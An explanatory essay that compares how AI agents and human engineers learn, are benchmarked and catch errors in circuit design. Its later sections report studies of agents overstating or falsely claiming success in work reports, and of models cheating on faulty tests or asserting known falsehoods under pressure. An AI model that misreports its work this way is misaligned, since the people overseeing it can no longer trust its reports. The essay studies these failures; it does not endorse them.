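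Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They came to the question from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders who usually thought of one good plan and carried it out without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of his predictions, but the results showed they were almost worthless. The two agreed that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, and that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is predictable enough to contain patterns and the expert has had a chance to learn them.

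Circuit design meets these conditions in some areas but not in others. An engineer who has measured hundreds of op-amp stages can reasonably trust a quick judgement about the bandwidth of a new one. A judgement about which boards will fail after five years in a hot factory deserves less trust, because the engineer may never hear what happened to them.

### Attempts, delay and memory

The differences between the two kinds of learner are largest in the number of attempts and in what each one keeps.

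| | Model in training | Agent during a task | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Hundreds in a few minutes on small tasks | A few to hundreds | Many simulations a day, but few manufactured boards |
| Delay before feedback | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours | Seconds in simulation, weeks for a board |
| Feedback | Often one number per attempt | Logs and measurements | Measurements, explanations and answers to questions |
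| What remains afterwards | Changed weights, shared by every copy | Saved files and notes | Memory, some of it lost over time |

SiliconGym generated and scored 256 Verilog answers in 90 seconds. An engineer who received a new board every two weeks for 40 years would see 1,040 boards. At that rate, SiliconGym would generate and score as many answers in about six minutes. This comparison overstates the difference, because a small Verilog module is much simpler than a board and the engineer also runs simulations between boards.

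An engineer learns more from each attempt than a model does. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training program receives only a pass or a failure and applies the same advantage to every token in the design. A failure does not show whether the bias resistor or the transistor width was at fault. An engineer who finds an unwanted offset of 200 millivolts can trace it to the first op-amp and remember to check for offset in every later design. Some training systems recover part of this detail. The checks in *SAFTAC*, for example, return the reason for a failure, such as bad syntax, a simulation that didn't run or a missed specification.

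Every copy of a model has what the model learned in training, whereas an engineer has to teach colleagues one by one. Lessons from individual projects are harder to pass on, but Diode's private library makes them available to both agents and engineers. Each entry contains a tested circuit, its layout and notes from earlier projects, so neither Claude nor a new employee has to work these out again.

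### Do models only need feedback to use what they know?

In reply to krupan's question about human engineers, one commenter argued that models already have most of the information they need for board layout, because they were trained on text from the internet, but need fast feedback to learn how to use it. The commenter said that people, by contrast, learn to act while they acquire the knowledge.

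Research on mathematics supports the claim about models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose success rate on competition problems had risen from 10.0 to 19.3 percent through reinforcement learning. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. Replacing these tokens, about 4 percent of the total, recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the original model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent. That word contains no mathematics, so this gain must have come from abilities the model already had.

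The circuit results partly agree. On RTLLM v2, reinforcement learning raised CodeV-R1's success rate by 10.8 percentage points with one attempt per task but by only 4.6 points with ten. Much of the benefit came from solving in fewer attempts what the model could already solve in several. But on VerilogEval v2, both figures rose by 3.6 points. Xu and colleagues also applied the SLIC training to Qwen3-8B, an older model with twice as many parameters. It reached only 39.8 percent on the familiar amplifier types, compared with 87.1 percent for the newer model, so the same kind of feedback helped a model with a better starting point much more.

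Feedback alone helps a model less when it lacks the necessary knowledge. Cai and colleagues measured the share of mathematics problems a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 percentage points. Their method, which added a few worked solutions near the model's limit, raised it by 9.8 points. In the Verilog work, the original model solved 54.6 percent of the VerilogEval tasks with ten attempts at each. After studying worked examples, it solved 65.2 percent with one attempt. The examples evidently taught it something it could not reliably find by itself.

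None of these experiments varied how quickly feedback arrived, so they don't show that it must be fast. Speed still matters because this kind of training needs many attempts. If 256 attempts took two weeks each and ran one after another, a single batch would take almost ten years.

The commenter was less accurate about people. Engineering students also learn a lot of theory before they can use it, and need a laboratory to find out what they have misunderstood. Unlike models, they can learn from a handful of failures, especially when somebody explains them.

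### When agents take over the junior work

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operators get less practice. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, and that later operators won't have those skills.

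Agents could create the same problem in circuit design. At Diode, Claude reads datasheets, chooses supporting parts, drafts schematics and suggests where to place capacitors, and engineers review the results. Ur Rehman argues that this lets layout engineers concentrate on harder questions, such as routing strategy and signal quality. That makes sense for engineers who already know the basics, but graduates have traditionally learned them by doing the work that Claude now does. Someone who has never chosen a regulator's capacitors may not notice when an agent chooses the wrong ones.

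The loss may be smaller than it looks if much of this work was naïve practice. Companies could also replace the work with better training, such as having junior engineers design a circuit before they see the agent's version, or planting faults in designs for them to find. But planted faults teach people to recognise only the faults that somebody thought of. Bainbridge raised a similar objection to training on simulators.

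The evidence so far comes from other fields. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in about 28 percent of patients before its introduction and 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

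*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, and those without one scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill that engineers need when they review an agent's circuit. Among participants with the assistant, those who asked it for explanations tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

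## How models and engineers are evaluated

Shen and Tamkin gave their programmers a written test to find out what they had learned. The developers of circuit benchmarks instead give an agent a job and grade its files when it stops. They rarely ask it questions.

### From a layout file to a score

*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark from Nova-Silicon, tests how well agents draw the layouts of analog circuits. Its 40 tasks include amplifiers, oscillators and power-management circuits. For each task, the agent gets a netlist that it must not change, the electrical requirements and some test scripts. It has three hours, no internet access and a set of free programs for drawing, DRC, LVS, parasitic extraction and SPICE simulation, which it can run any number of times.

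Grading starts after the agent has stopped. A separate program takes the layout file, brings in its own reference circuit and tests, and repeats every check. Nothing the agent reported about its results affects the score, which is

score = w₁G + L(w₂ + w₃D) + E(w₄A + w₅Q + w₆F)

G is 1 if the agent submitted a file, L is 1 if the layout passes LVS, and D is 1 if it passes DRC. Otherwise each is 0. A measures compactness, Q measures engineering quality (such as how well paired transistors match), and F is the share of electrical tests that the layout passes. E is 1 if the layout passes LVS and has an acceptable shape, and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1.

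Because of L and E, a neat layout of the wrong circuit scores almost zero. The table shows results for some of the agents. Percentages are of all attempts, and an accepted layout is one that meets every criterion.

| Model or system | Agent harness | Passed LVS | Passed all electrical tests | Accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novara | Its own | 100% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.815 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 98.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 0.748 |
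| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 69.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 0.478 |
| GLM-5.3 | InternBootcamp | 65.0% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 0.463 |
| Kimi-K3 | Kimi Code | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.290 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Kimi Code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.096 |

Kimi-K2.6 never drew the right circuit, so its score of 0.096 comes entirely from credit for submitting files. The order of the top systems depends on what is scored. Novara, Nova-Silicon's own system built for analog layout, did best on engineering quality, but GPT-6 Astra would rank first on electrical tests alone.

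All of these agents would score higher on a benchmark with fewer checks. *ICLayout-Bench* (2026) notes that the benchmark for an earlier tool, GLayout, covered only whether the code compiled and whether the layout passed DRC and LVS. *ICLayout-Bench* also grades electrical performance and area. GLM-5.3 with OpenCode would have succeeded 69 percent of the time instead of 35 percent if LVS had been the only check.

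Because of the three-hour limit, the scores also depend on speed. Nova-Silicon reached the GPT models through OpenAI's service and ran the others on its own computers. The GPT agents finished small circuits early and spent more time on large ones, while several of the open models had already used much of their time on the small ones. On faster computers, those models might have completed more rounds of repair and scored higher.

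### One try or several

Nova-Silicon ran every agent three times on each task, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators can summarise these runs in several ways. Suppose agent X has a 30 percent chance of success on every task, while agent Y always solves the same three tasks out of every ten and never solves the other seven.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 30% | 30% |
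| At least one success in three tries | 66% | 30% |
| Success on all three tries | 3% | 30% |

X's 66 percent is 1 − 0.7³, and its 3 percent is 0.3³. A company that can test three candidates and keep the one that works should prefer X. If it can't reliably recognise the working design, it should prefer Y, at least for the kinds of task Y can do. A published score of 66 percent is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the number of tries.

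Evaluators often run an agent more times than the number they want to report. If c of n attempts passed, the estimated chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularised this formula in 2021 with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With 3 passes in 10 attempts, the estimate for five tries is 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent. Putting 30 percent into the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, which on average is too low.

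Repeated runs also help to show how much of a difference could be luck. For a success rate p measured over n independent attempts, the margin of error that covers the true rate about 95 percent of the time is roughly

±2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Three runs on each of 40 tasks make 120 attempts, so a success rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. But attempts on the same circuit tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the effective sample size would be 40, and the margin would be about 14 points. Novara's lead over GPT-6 Astra in accepted layouts was 1.7 points, or two layouts out of 120.

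Smaller benchmarks have wider margins of error. Wong's total of 396 runs is consistent with six agents attempting each of the 33 tasks twice. If so, each agent made only 18 analog attempts, and a success rate of 35 percent would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The benchmark can show that agents in general often fail, but ranking two similar agents would take far more runs.

### EEBench and its constraint solver

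EEBench began as an internal test. One of its developers explained in the discussion that krupan joined that they had spent a lot of time working out which model to use in atopile's own agent harness, and thought the results were worth sharing. The developer wrote that most electrical engineers judge a design by intuition and long experience, so the team tried to turn that judgement into rules that a program could apply.

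Much of EEBench's tooling came from atopile, including the simulation, the ERC and DRC, and the models of common parts. Atopile also has a constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of requirements can all be met at once. EEBench uses the solver for quantities such as operating temperature, voltage ranges and cumulative tolerances.

A small invented example shows why ranges matter. An agent has to reduce a 5-volt supply to no more than 3.3 volts with two resistors, and chooses 5.6 kilohms above 10 kilohms. The output is 5 × 10 / 15.6, or 3.21 volts, and a simulation with those values passes. But the supply may be 5 percent high and each resistor 1 percent off. In the worst case

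output = 5.25 × 10.1 / (10.1 + 5.544) = 3.39 volts

and the design fails. A solver that works with ranges finds this without anyone having to choose the bad combination for a simulation. Changing the upper resistor to 6.2 kilohms brings the worst case down to 3.27 volts.

GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3 percent on EEBench, plus or minus 10 points. This was about the same as Claude Opus 5, but GPT-6 Astra was cheaper and faster. The margin is wide enough that a model scoring 75 percent would not clearly be better. If each task is pass or fail and the margin is a 95 percent confidence interval, it corresponds to roughly 80 independent attempts.

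One commenter called the benchmark a thinly veiled advertisement for atopile. The company gains if readers conclude that agents work well with its software, but this gives it little reason to favour one model over another, and its developers needed an accurate ranking for their own product. A bigger problem is that EEBench measures how well a model designs boards as atopile code, so the ranking could differ for agents that edit KiCad files directly.

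### Whole chips and whole boards

A month after the EEBench discussion, the chip maker Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a benchmark called Build-a-Chip-Bench. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6 percent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. William Wang, the chief executive of ChipAgents, said the benchmark was harder than existing ones because it covers the whole chip design process, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*.

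*AnalogLayoutWorld* describes the range of this kind of work as "workload-to-GDS", where the workload is the computing job the chip must do and GDS is the file format for a finished layout. An agent that starts from a workload has to choose an architecture, write the Verilog, test it, turn it into gates and lay them out. The risk of an error compounds over these stages, as in any long task, so a model can be good at each stage and still do badly overall.

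ChipAgents has a commercial interest too. The Next Web's *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design* reports that the company builds agents that design and test chips and has raised about $134 million in total. The company could benefit from a benchmark that general-purpose models fail, because its own product is specialised. Wang wouldn't say whether Nvidia is an investor or a customer.

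*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested six models on complete board schematics, using 300 open-source projects and 2,914 datasheets. The models divided each board into modules, assigned the parts, wired each module and then joined the modules. A program compared the connections with rules written for each project, and then a SPICE simulation tested whether the voltages and currents stayed within safe limits.

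Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 77.7 percent on the connection rules, 67.9 percent in simulation and 8.15 percent of designs correct overall. The overall figure can be so much lower because many things must be right on the same board. With ten independent checks and a 78 percent chance of passing each, a design would pass all of them about 8 percent of the time.

These results are weak evidence about current agents, because the models are old and were not shown the results of the checks, so they could not fix their errors. The rules may also reject good designs, and Qiu and colleagues concede that no single rule can cover all the valid ways to design a circuit. *EDA Bench* partly avoids this problem by grading a board's external behaviour. In their discussion, Qiu and colleagues also state that most models did better in simulation than on the connection rules, but the averages they report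 show the opposite for all six.

| Benchmark | The agent starts with | The agent hands in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnalogLayoutWorld* | A finished analog netlist | A layout | GPT-6 Astra, 70.8% accepted |
| EEBench | A board design task in atopile | A design in code | GPT-6 Astra, 69.3% |
| Build-a-Chip-Bench | A chip design task | A design taken through the whole process | Claude Fable 5.1, 16.6% |
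| *HWE-Bench* | Requirements and datasheets | A board schematic as a netlist | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.15% correct |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows because the models, the amount of work and the definition of success all differ. For example, 70.8 percent in one row and 16.6 percent in another don't show that GPT-6 Astra is four times as good as Fable 5.1.

### The same model in another harness

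A model can get very different scores even on a single benchmark. The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives results for the same model in two agent harnesses.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations to fit the context window. The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

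| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning seems to matter a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000, probably because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

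ARC Prize now publishes both scores because a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other harness shows what a customer can get by using the features designed for the model. Neither score is the model's true ability, but an engineering team choosing an agent mostly needs the second kind, measured with the harness it will use.

A change of harness does not always have such a large effect. The *AnalogLayoutWorld* table lists three models twice because Nova-Silicon ran each in two harnesses. GLM-5.3 had 42 accepted layouts out of 120 in one and 33 in the other. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash had 17 and 15, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 10 and 11. These differences could easily be due to chance. Both harnesses let the agent work with files and run the same programs, whereas the Standard harness in the ARC tests removed something the model depended on.

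### Licences, reviews and a record of past work

No engineer takes anything like 120 graded attempts at a circuit. Employers and the state instead combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

In the United States, state boards license engineers. The usual route is an accredited degree, a first examination of 110 questions, about four years of supervised work and a second examination, which for electrical engineers has 80 questions. Both examinations test knowledge of basic theory and the rules, and candidates don't have to build anything. Practical ability is left to the supervised years. Many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so plenty of people design circuits for a living without a licence.

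A licence also makes engineers personally answerable for the plans they sign and seal, and the board can suspend or revoke it for careless work. An agent has no licence, so responsibility for its designs stays with whoever approves them.

In design reviews, colleagues look for faults, but over time they also learn whose work needs a second look. Managers consider the engineer's record of finished products as well. That record is more realistic than any examination but contains few cases. Suppose an engineer's boards work the first time 60 percent of the time. Out of five boards, at least four will work with a probability of

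5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.34

So one in three such engineers will appear to succeed at least 80 percent of the time. An engineer's record also depends on how difficult the boards were and which colleagues checked them.

### How well hiring tests predict performance

Employers without such a record use interviews and tests. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. A work sample is a task from the job, such as finding the fault in an amplifier.

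Psychologists measure how well these methods work by correlating candidates' results with their later performance. The correlation is 0 if the test predicts nothing and 1 if it predicts perfectly. For many years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2022, a reanalysis by Sackett and colleagues, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered most of them.

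| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the 2022 estimates, assuming that test results and performance both follow a bell curve. The chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates also performs better is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A coin toss would pick the better performer 50 percent of the time.

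The two reviews disagree about how much to correct for applicants who were never hired. Employers have performance ratings only for the people they hired, who tend to have scored well, and a test looks less useful when everyone's scores are similar. Researchers adjust for this, but Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier adjustments had often been too large. The figures may not hold for circuit designers, because they cover many occupations and most of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings.

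These correlations are modest, but psychologists have measured them. Benchmark builders rarely check whether models with higher scores produce better designs for customers. Nova-Silicon found that the general-purpose agents ranked roughly as one would expect from their programming ability. This is somewhat reassuring, but it only compares one kind of test with another.

### Is it worth measuring one person closely?

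A commenter replying to krupan gave an economic reason why nobody builds benchmarks for engineers. People are not reproducible, the commenter wrote, so accurately measuring one person's skill brings much less benefit than measuring a model's, and the benchmark would cost at least as much to make.

The claim about benefit is largely right. Suppose a careful test identifies which of two candidates produces working designs 2 percentage points more often. If the candidates are models and a company will use the better one for 10,000 designs, it gets 200 more working designs. If they are engineers and the better one will design 50 boards, it gets one more. Others who use the same model in a similar harness can also rely on the result, whereas a test of one engineer is useful only to that engineer's employers.

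But a model's score goes out of date quickly. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, GLM-5.2 had no accepted layouts, while its successor, GLM-5.3, had an acceptance rate of 35 percent in the same harness. If a new version arrives after 2,500 of the 10,000 designs, the company has gained 50 working designs from the old test instead of 200, and it has to test again. An engineer's abilities change more slowly, so a good assessment stays useful for longer.

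The cost of testing people depends on the task. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its games to obtain a human baseline. It paid each participant $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game completed. With about nine games per session, the basic fee came to $12.78 per game. Laying out circuits takes far longer. An engineer who needed a day for each of Nova-Silicon's 40 layouts would be busy for eight working weeks.

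Repeating the test would not work either, because an engineer remembers the circuit and will probably do better the second time, whereas a model can start its second run with no memory of the first. Examiners have to write new questions of equal difficulty, which adds to the cost.

Large employers have nevertheless measured people in detail. In the 1980s, the US Army's Project A assessed thousands of soldiers using hands-on job tests, written tests and supervisor ratings. The Army recruits many people for the same jobs every year, so a small improvement in selection applied to many decisions. The value of a measurement depends on how many decisions it informs, and for most circuit designers that number is small.

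Agent benchmarks could make work samples cheaper to grade, because a program that grades a model's circuit layout can also grade a person's. A company could give a job applicant one of the smaller benchmark circuits and grade the result automatically at almost no extra cost. The hiring research suggests that this would predict performance only moderately well, and a single circuit would be a very small sample, but the employer would have a measured result to consider alongside the interview.

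## Why outside checks matter more for a model than for an engineer

Engineers depend on outside checks too. Simulators and rule checkers exist because people make mistakes in circuits, and even with these tools most new chips don't work the first time. Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, surveys the industry every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Its report *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects had first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version could go into production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024.

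Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports in its summary that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule. The survey had 604 participants, 320 of them on chip projects and the rest on FPGAs. If all 320 answered the question, 5 percent is 16 projects, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The drop from 14.4 percent is too large to be chance, but it might come from a change in who answered, since many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify.

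Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, gives earlier success rates of 32 percent for 2020 and 24 percent for 2022, which make the drop look even more dramatic. But Siemens recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating the two periods as equivalent. Siemens also sells verification tools, so alarming numbers help its business, although its chief verification scientist declines to blame any single cause.

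The claim therefore can't be that engineers manage without checks. It has to be that a check prevents more false passes when a model makes the design. Suppose a designer produces w wrong first drafts and notices a share s of them without outside help. A check then catches a share d of the rest. The number of wrong designs that the check prevents is

w × (1 − s) × d

Suppose two designers each produce 100 wrong drafts, and a check catches 90 percent of the ones they miss. If the first designer notices 60 percent of their own wrong drafts and the second notices 20 percent, the check catches 36 for the first and 72 for the second. But if the second designer had produced only 50 wrong drafts, the check would catch 36 for each. A model that makes fewer mistakes than an engineer could therefore need the check less, even if it is worse at noticing them.

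An experiment could directly measure whether outside checks help agents more than engineers by giving both the same circuits, with and without simulators and rule checks. The studies below test either models or people, never both on the same circuit, so they allow only an indirect comparison.

### Finding one's own mistakes

Early language models were bad at reviewing their own work. In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reconsider its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which ones were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent. A review improves the results only if

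(1 − p) × f > p × b

where p is the share of answers that are right at first, f is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and b is the share of right answers that it spoils. At 95.5 percent, f has to be more than 21 times b.

A year later, Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this research. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), they found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves using only feedback from language models, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

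*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models can't see their own mistakes or just don't look for them. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. A model would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but would often leave the same error uncorrected in its own answer. Across 14 models that had not been trained to reason at length, the average "blind spot" was 64.5 percent, meaning that a model that corrected 80 percent of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28 percent of the same errors in its own answer.

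Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3 percent of the blind spot, so the ability to correct the error was already there. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show finished answers and rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 percent.

Newer reasoning models get many such examples. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible failure, such as a contradiction, from those prompted by uncertainty alone. Ordinary models rarely made corrections from uncertainty alone, but these accounted for 179 of 755 successful corrections in the reasoning model Qwen3-8B.

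So the blind spot seems to result from particular training methods. People have a version of it too. The psychologists Daneman and Stainton reported in 1993 that students found it harder to spot errors in their own essays than in someone else's.

Removing the blind spot doesn't solve most of the problem, though. When Tsui presented models' naturally occurring mistakes as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the others. An agent that has never learned about input offset won't find it by rereading its netlist, with or without a "Wait".

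More recent models also struggle to judge complete pieces of work by reading them. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents repair software in 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Another agent running on the same model then read each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. It could search the code but couldn't run tests.

| Model | Repairs that were correct | Average estimate |
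|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Good and bad repairs got similar estimates. This is a more serious problem than the optimism, which a manager could correct for by subtracting 40 or 50 points. Given one good and one bad repair, the reviewing agent rated the good one higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised this to 64 percent for Claude but didn't help GPT.

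Experienced engineers can be badly overconfident too. In a 1976 study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, seven prominent soil engineers predicted how high a test embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none did. If the ranges were well judged and the errors independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 times. But the engineers were all predicting the same embankment, so one unexpected property of the clay could have made them all miss.

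Self-review may even become less productive as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models no longer make shallow, easily fixed errors, and the deeper errors that remain are harder to correct. This hypothesis is based on a few old models, but the same would be true of engineers, whose colleagues can usually find a shallow error, such as a missing resistor, without a simulator.

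Better self-correction methods help somewhat. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write their reasoning as separate steps, find the first wrong step and start again from there. Without any outside signal, this fixed more answers than it broke. A circuit agent could use the same method on its calculations, but it would still need SPICE to learn how leakage affects the gain.

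### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A mistake that stays in an agent's working history can make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a long series of simple steps, giving each model the plan and all the facts it needed. They then planted errors in the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

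Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps, but in 5 percent once its history contains a mistake. Over 100 steps, it will make about 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the rate stayed at 1 percent. If a check catches the first mistake and the harness removes it from the history, this also prevents some later mistakes. The reliability formula for the feedback loop omits this benefit because it treats the steps as independent.

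Even agents that reason have a related habit of choosing an approach early and interpreting whatever happens next as progress. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents real machine-learning research problems. In one run, an agent said its program was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, while the method it was supposed to improve scored 3,395. It had made similar predictions after earlier code changes without first running a comparison. When the results were poor, agents in these runs adjusted the settings or trained for longer instead of questioning the approach.

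In 1991, Jansson and Smith showed some human designers an example solution before asking for their own ideas. Those designers tended to copy the example's features, including its flaws, an effect known as design fixation. Psychologists also find that people slow down after noticing an error, but their next response isn't reliably more accurate.

The planted-error effect thus occurs mainly in older models, while early commitment occurs in both models and people. Agents are more exposed because they can take hundreds of steps before a person looks at their work. An engineer who spends two days improving a circuit that can't work will probably talk to a colleague who might notice the problem. An agent needs a scheduled comparison with the specification instead.

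### Claims of success

An agent that has missed a mistake may report success in good faith, but agents also make claims that go beyond what they have tested. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that agents gave software developers with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports, or 37 percent, at least one claim was false or unsupported. Each report contained about six checkable claims, and at least one in eight of these claims was false or unsupported.

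Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69 percent, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. One agent rebuilt a plug-in, tested it with a stand-in for the main program and told the user it should "start normally". It hung when the user tried it. Another agent fixed a website and reported it as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. A circuit agent could make the same mistake by quoting a simulation of the old netlist.

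The rate of false success claims depends on whether they are counted as a share of failures or of all success claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had completed the task. When the agents failed, they claimed success 45 percent of the time in conversations for an airline and 47 percent in those for a shop. But they succeeded in most conversations, so if they always reported those successes, about 7 percent of all their success claims were false.

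In the telephone company tasks, the agents claimed success in only 3 percent of their failures. The simulated customer could check the result, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed problems before the conversation ended. Only one of the three settings allowed this, so the difference could have another cause. The rate of false claims also varied between models, from 13 to 89 percent of failures, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce it.

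Having a second model read the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the database. Given one false success and one real one, none of Advani's judging models picked out the false one more than 65 percent of the time. Confident closing words misled them. Yang and colleagues got much better results by having GPT-6 Astra compare each claim with the commands and outputs in the record. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims when it had a guide to the common types, and 60 percent when it was only asked to look for them. Part of the improvement may come from using a newer model.

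Agents' reports of failure are more reliable than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. A team with limited time can mostly accept reports of failure and spend that time checking claims of success.

None of these studies measured how often engineers announce success too early, so they can't show that models do it more. Honesty also hasn't improved steadily across models. Anthropic found its Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false. For circuits, a simple remedy is for the harness to compute the gain itself, as Li and Kim's does, so that the agent's opinion of the gain doesn't affect the result.

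### Experience and the habit of asking

The specification for the two-stage amplifier set no limit on offset. An engineer who remembered a sensor board ruined by offset would probably add one or ask what the amplifier was for, but a model has only read about such boards and might do neither.

The evidence on how much this matters is anecdotal. In the EEBench discussion on Hacker News, one commenter found that recent models draw mostly competent schematics from well-known parts if they are given the datasheets and lists of known faults. The same commenter wrote that models quickly fail on complex analog or radio circuits, because a good designer puts a lot of implicit knowledge into a board. Another described a model's success with a family of logic chips that has been in use for 60 years, and a reply pointed out how much has been written about those chips. Models seem to make up for their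 lack of experience best in areas where people have already written down what they learned from theirs.

Experience helps people avoid mistakes they have met before, but it helps much less with new ones. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let programs infer secret data from the timing of a processor's operations. Janapa Reddi and Tschand point out that the hardware worked as its designers intended. Some of the industry's most experienced engineers had specified processors without ruling out this kind of leak.

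Instruments can give an agent some of the contact with hardware that it otherwise lacks. A commenter on Hacker News was struggling to control an electronic-paper display and had misidentified both its model and its resolution. The commenter pointed a webcam at the display and told Claude to get full control of it and confirm the result in the camera image. The camera gave Claude a way to discover that its user had given it wrong information, and Claude more or less finished within a couple of hours.

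Whether a model asks questions depends partly on its instructions. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on short contradictory tasks when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain any faulty test. But an ambiguous sentence is harder to notice than a contradiction. Janapa Reddi and Tschand give the example of two processors that share memory. If processor A writes to an address and processor B reads it afterwards, B must get the value A wrote. This rule is ambiguous when A and B run on different clocks, because somebody has to decide what "afterwards" means.

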